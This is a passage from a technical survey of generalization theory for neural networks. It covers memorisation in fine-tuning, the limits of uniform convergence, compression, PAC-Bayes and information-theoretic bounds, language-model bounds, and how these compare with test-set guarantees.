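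Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a case in which memorising the training set went along with better results. They fine-tuned models on long worked solutions and always used 51,200 single-example updates, either as one pass over many examples or as many passes over a few. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions:

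| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

By 32 epochs, all three models predicted every token of the training solutions they were checked on. Accuracy generally rose until the models were close to this point, even though validation loss was already increasing. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, though much of the reasoning in them may still be sound.

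A user who stopped at the lowest validation loss would therefore have stopped too soon. The guarantee for choosing a checkpoint on held-out data still holds, because it covers only the loss measured on the validation set. That loss is computed on each token of a given solution, while the benchmarks score the final answer. Part of the gain came from Olmo3-7B finishing more of its answers, as the share it completed rose from 24% after one epoch to about 89% after 32.

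More repetition did not always improve accuracy. Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its best accuracy between 8 and 128 epochs. The number of different examples also fell from 6,400 to 400, so the experiment does not show whether the repetition or the smaller training set caused the decline.

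## Error bounds computed for a network after training

The theorems so far follow gradient descent from its starting point, and none gives a useful bound for the large image classifiers and language models in practical use. Another kind of guarantee bounds the finished network's population risk using its training error and some other measured property, such as how far the network can be compressed, without analyzing how it was trained. The bound is vacuous if it is no better than guessing.

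### Bounds that cover every network of a given size

The oldest approach, uniform convergence, bounds the largest gap between empirical and population risk over a whole class, here all networks of a given design. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed experimentally why this fails. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Both times, the network fitted every training label. Its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

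The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other, with the same architecture, optimiser and settings. A bound that depends only on these has to cover both runs, so it cannot be below 90 points. This rules out bounds based on the number of weights, on the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, or on worst-case stability. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a small network can fit any labels, since $2n+d$ weights are enough for $n$ distinct inputs of dimension $d$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is about 103,000 weights.

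Explicit regularisation does not explain the difference either. Removing both data augmentation and weight decay lowered test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

### Uniform convergence over trained networks only

Theorists responded by restricting the class to networks that SGD might find, such as those whose weights stay near their starting values. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) restricted the class as far as possible, to only the predictors that the algorithm returns on typical training sets. They proved that uniform convergence can still fail even though all of these predictors predict well.

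Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $\|u\|^2=1/n$, and a noise part of $D$ Gaussian coordinates with a total variance of 32. Training takes one gradient step from zero, which adds $y_ix_i$ to the weights for every training example. With $D=1{,}000\,n$, the score multiplied by the correct label is roughly as follows:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
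|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 |

The classifier gets about one new example in 25,000 wrong. But if we reverse the noise in every training example, it gets all of them wrong, even though the reversed set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original.

A uniform convergence bound may fail on an unlikely collection of training sets, but that collection must be the same for every predictor. If it has probability at most a quarter, then with probability at least one half it contains neither the training set nor its reversed twin. The bound must then hold on a data set where a predictor with a small population error $\varepsilon$ has error 1, so the bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

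Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell like $n^{-1/2}$, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. In five-layer networks trained on handwritten digits one example at a time, test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, while two published bounds based on the size of the weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. The bounds scaled better with $n$ when the batches were larger.

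Nagarajan and Kolter state the limits of their argument. It concerns two-sided bounds on the gap, although they show that it also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds in these examples. It does not rule out that uniform convergence could succeed with explicit regularisation. Uniform convergence does work for early-stopped logistic regression, where the weights stay in a small ball, whereas in the linear example above the norm of the weights grows like $\sqrt n$.

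The main reply came from Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They compare the trained predictor $\hat f$ with a surrogate $g$ and split the generalization gap into three parts:

$$L(\hat f)-\hat L_n(\hat f)=\big[L(\hat f)-L(g)\big]+\big[L(g)-\hat L_n(g)\big]+\big[\hat L_n(g)-\hat L_n(\hat f)\big].$$

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and $g$ may come from a much simpler class than $\hat f$. For the minimum-norm interpolator in least squares, $g$ is the interpolator of the same inputs with noise-free labels. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, uniform convergence fails for $\hat f$ but holds for $g$, and the resulting risk bound is close to the original one. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) studies the sphere example with an explicit formula for a network trained by gradient descent.

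The reply keeps uniform convergence as one step in a proof. Bounding the other two differences still requires knowledge of the algorithm and the data, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

### Networks that fit in few bits

A bound can also be larger for networks with longer descriptions. The descriptions come from a code, fixed before the data are seen, that assigns each network $f$ in some collection a string of $C(f)$ bits. No string may be the beginning of another, so Kraft's inequality gives $\sum_f2^{-C(f)}\le1$.

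Let the loss lie between 0 and 1. For one fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap above $\varepsilon$ to $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Choose a different $\varepsilon$ for each network, so that this limit equals $\delta\,2^{-C(f)}$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the collection therefore satisfies

$$L(f)\le\hat L_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{C(f)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

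Because the bound holds for all the networks at once, it holds for whichever one training selects.

With 1.2 million examples, a network described in 400,000 bits has a gap of at most 0.34. A network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each has a bound of about 15, which is useless. The bound drops below 1 only when the description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example, or 0.14 bits per weight for this network. A useful bound therefore requires compressing the network drastically, by rounding its weights or by restricting how training may change them, and the guarantee then applies to the compressed copy.

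Unlike bounds based on architecture alone, this one distinguishes networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random ones. A network that fits $n$ random labels from ten classes encodes all the labels, so its description needs at least $n\log_210$ bits on average. This length alone makes the bound at least $\sqrt{(\ln10)/2}\approx1.07$ for any $n$.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea to a distribution over networks. Fix a distribution $P$ before seeing the data, and let training produce another distribution $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

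$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}L(f)\le\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\hat L_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\ln(Q/P)$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If $Q$ is a single network and $P(f)=2^{-C(f)}$, this divergence is $C(f)\ln2$, and we are back at the compression bound apart from a logarithm.

The gain comes from networks that still work when their weights are perturbed, because those weights need not be specified precisely. If $P$ and $Q$ add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the starting and trained weights, respectively, the divergence is the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by $2s^2$. With 50,000 examples and weights that moved a distance of 10, the bound on the gap is 0.22 if the network tolerates $s=0.1$ but 2.2 if it tolerates only $s=0.01$.

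Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to compute the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network. The bound applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from $Q$ for each prediction.

### Language models

Text poses an additional problem because the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a language model learns to predict are not independent. Treating whole documents as the examples solves this but leaves far fewer examples. Sanae Lotfi and her coauthors obtained non-vacuous bounds this way in 2024, but they had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which made their predictions much worse.

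Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, count individual tokens instead, building on later work by Lotfi's group. Let $\ell_k$ be a fixed model's loss on token $k$ and $\bar\ell_k$ its expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. Whatever the preceding text, $\bar\ell_k-\ell_k$ averages zero. Sums of these differences therefore form a martingale, and their averages concentrate around zero much as averages of independent variables do. The argument with codes then extends the bound to all models at once.

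The bound depends on the description length per token, $c$. Compute-optimal models, whose size and amount of data give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, have about 20 tokens per weight. With $b$ bits per weight, $c\approx b\ln2/20$, and the excess over the training loss is at most

$$c\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt c+\sqrt{2c}+\text{loss from rounding the weights},$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation. The term $\sqrt{2c}$ pays for mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions, without which the loss on one token could be arbitrarily large. An older martingale inequality would give a leading term of order $\sqrt c\,\ln V$ instead of $c\ln V$.

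For $V=50{,}000$ and $b=3$, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2, so the bound is almost twice the training loss. It is still far from vacuous, because uniform guessing has a loss of about 11.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The bound improved with model size because $\Sigma$ and the rounding loss fell. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because rounding degraded it too much.

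They also estimated the description length from the training curve. If a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a model on each token as it is transmitted, the total message length is the sum of the losses on those tokens. Subtracting the final model's loss on the same text gives an estimate of the information the model has absorbed. This estimate grew only like the square root of the number of tokens, so $c$ should fall with scale, but at the sizes tested it gave worse bounds than counting bits per weight.

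The guarantee covers the rounded and smoothed copy on redrawn tokens in the training texts, so it doesn't directly cover new documents or the quality of generated answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) looks for such bounds for models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Certifying the original network

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, bound the error of networks exactly as trained. They divide the input space into 200 regions and add to the training error a term that depends only on how many training examples fall in each region. For 30 ImageNet classifiers, the largest with 645 million weights, they report bounds between 30% and 56%. For one large network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the bound is 30.0% with the best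 partition.

The theorem cannot be correct as stated. For a given partition, the added term is the same for every model, between 26 and 37 percentage points. A lookup table that returns the right label for each training image and a wrong label for any other has zero training error, so the theorem would put its population error at no more than 37%, but that error is practically 100%. The proof conditions on the trained model and then treats the training examples in each region as fresh random draws, which is invalid because the model has been fitted to them. The reported numbers are therefore not guarantees. If the model were independent of the examples, they would form a test set, and Hoeffding's inequality would give an added term of 0.1 points.

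Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, do cover the original network, using a surrogate that is easier to certify. If the original errs on an input, then either the surrogate errs too or the two predict different labels. Hence

$$\text{error of original}\le\text{error of surrogate}+\text{probability that they disagree}.$$

Estimating the disagreement takes new inputs but no labels.

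One convolutional network for handwritten digits had a test error of 0.50%. The certified bound on its error was 3.45% with a compressed surrogate, 4.83% with a randomised one, and 1.79% with a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data. The 1.79% bound came from an ordinary test of that surrogate on the remaining examples, and used neither compression nor PAC-Bayes theory.

Even the other two rely heavily on held-out data. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained the compressed surrogate on half the training set, without counting that training in the bound, and then encoded only the later changes. The best bound came from changes that fit in about 30 bytes and barely improved the network, if at all. The randomised surrogate moved by a divergence of only 1.6 nats after its initial training. In both cases, the rest of the data served mostly as a test set for an already trained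 network.

### Information between the weights and the data

Information-theoretic bounds replace the description length by the mutual information $I(W;S)$, which measures how much the trained weights $W$ reveal about the training set $S$. For losses between 0 and 1, Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{generalization gap}]\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}}.$$

This holds on average over training sets, so it describes the algorithm and does not certify any particular network. If the weights always fit in $C$ bits, the information is at most $C\ln2$.

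For SGD with real-valued weights, the information can be infinite. Proofs therefore replace the trained weights $w$ by altered weights $\tilde w$ that reveal less, and use the identity

$$\text{gap}(w)=\text{gap}(\tilde w)+\big[\hat L_n(\tilde w)-\hat L_n(w)\big]-\big[L(\tilde w)-L(w)\big].$$

The alteration is usually Gaussian noise added to the weights. More noise hides more information about the training data but changes the training and test losses more. A network at a flat minimum tolerates more noise because its loss hardly responds to small changes in the weights. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, nevertheless found that with smaller batches, the true gap of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 shrank, but an earlier bound of this type grew.

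To fix this, they shift the weights before adding noise, by an amount that may depend on the data and the whole training run. The best shifts are large in flat directions and small in steep ones. The new bound is small if the weights from different training sets differ mainly in flat directions. In experiments, it tracked the true generalization gap as batch size, learning rate, label noise and network size changed, and it was much tighter than earlier bounds.

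Part of that closeness is by construction. In the experiments that vary batch size and learning rate, Peng and colleagues use a setting that shifts each network almost exactly to the average weights over many training sets. These average weights contain no information about any one training set, so the information term nearly vanishes. By the identity, the rest of the bound is then essentially the gap itself, estimated from gradients and curvatures. Peng and colleagues report that this remainder makes up most of the bound. They acknowledge that it requires the gradient and curvature of the population risk, which they estimated on held-out data, so the bound cannot certify a network from its training set alone.

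In 2023, Haghifam and colleagues constructed convex problems where the standard information-theoretic bounds for gradient descent stay above a constant, even though its excess risk can be of order $1/\sqrt n$. The shift restores that rate, but only by recovering, up to a constant, the stability bound of Bassily and colleagues.

### Why not use a test set?

For a network that is fixed before anyone looks at the test data, Hoeffding's inequality needs no code, prior or surrogate. With $m$ test examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the population error exceeds the test error by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, which is 0.012 for 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$. The table compares this with the bounds that Bazinet and colleagues computed on CIFAR-10, all at 99% confidence:

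| Guarantee | Network covered | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | compressed surrogate | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| PAC-Bayes | randomised surrogate | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Disagreement with compressed surrogate | original | 35.1% | 5.8% |
| Disagreement with randomised surrogate | original | 28.1% | 5.8% |
| Disagreement with surrogate tested on held-out data | original | 17.4% | 5.8% |
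| Test set of 10,000 labelled images | original | 7.4% | 5.8% |

Where labelled test data are available, the other bounds are clearly weaker certificates than a bound computed from those data. They have a practical advantage only when labels are scarce. For instance, the disagreement bound can show that a compressed copy of a model is safe to deploy. Bazinet and colleagues used unlabelled product reviews to certify that storing the weights of two language models in 4 bits raised their error rates by at most about 2 percentage points.

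The stronger argument for these bounds is that they explain why a network generalizes, whereas a test set shows only that it does. A compression bound, for instance, derives a small generalization gap from a property of the network. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) make this argument in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*. They use the number of internal features active on held-out text to bound the loss of two frozen language models, and concede that Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same text, would give a tighter bound. Their explanation is weaker than it looks, because the models are fixed before the test and the number of features therefore cannot be what makes the held-out loss reliable.

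Finzi and colleagues have a better claim to explaining generalization, because their bound uses the training data and depends substantially on the models' description length. The bound also predicts that larger compute-optimal models should have smaller generalization gaps. But the explanation is incomplete, as they acknowledge, because the training curve shows that a model has absorbed little information per token but not why training produces such a model.
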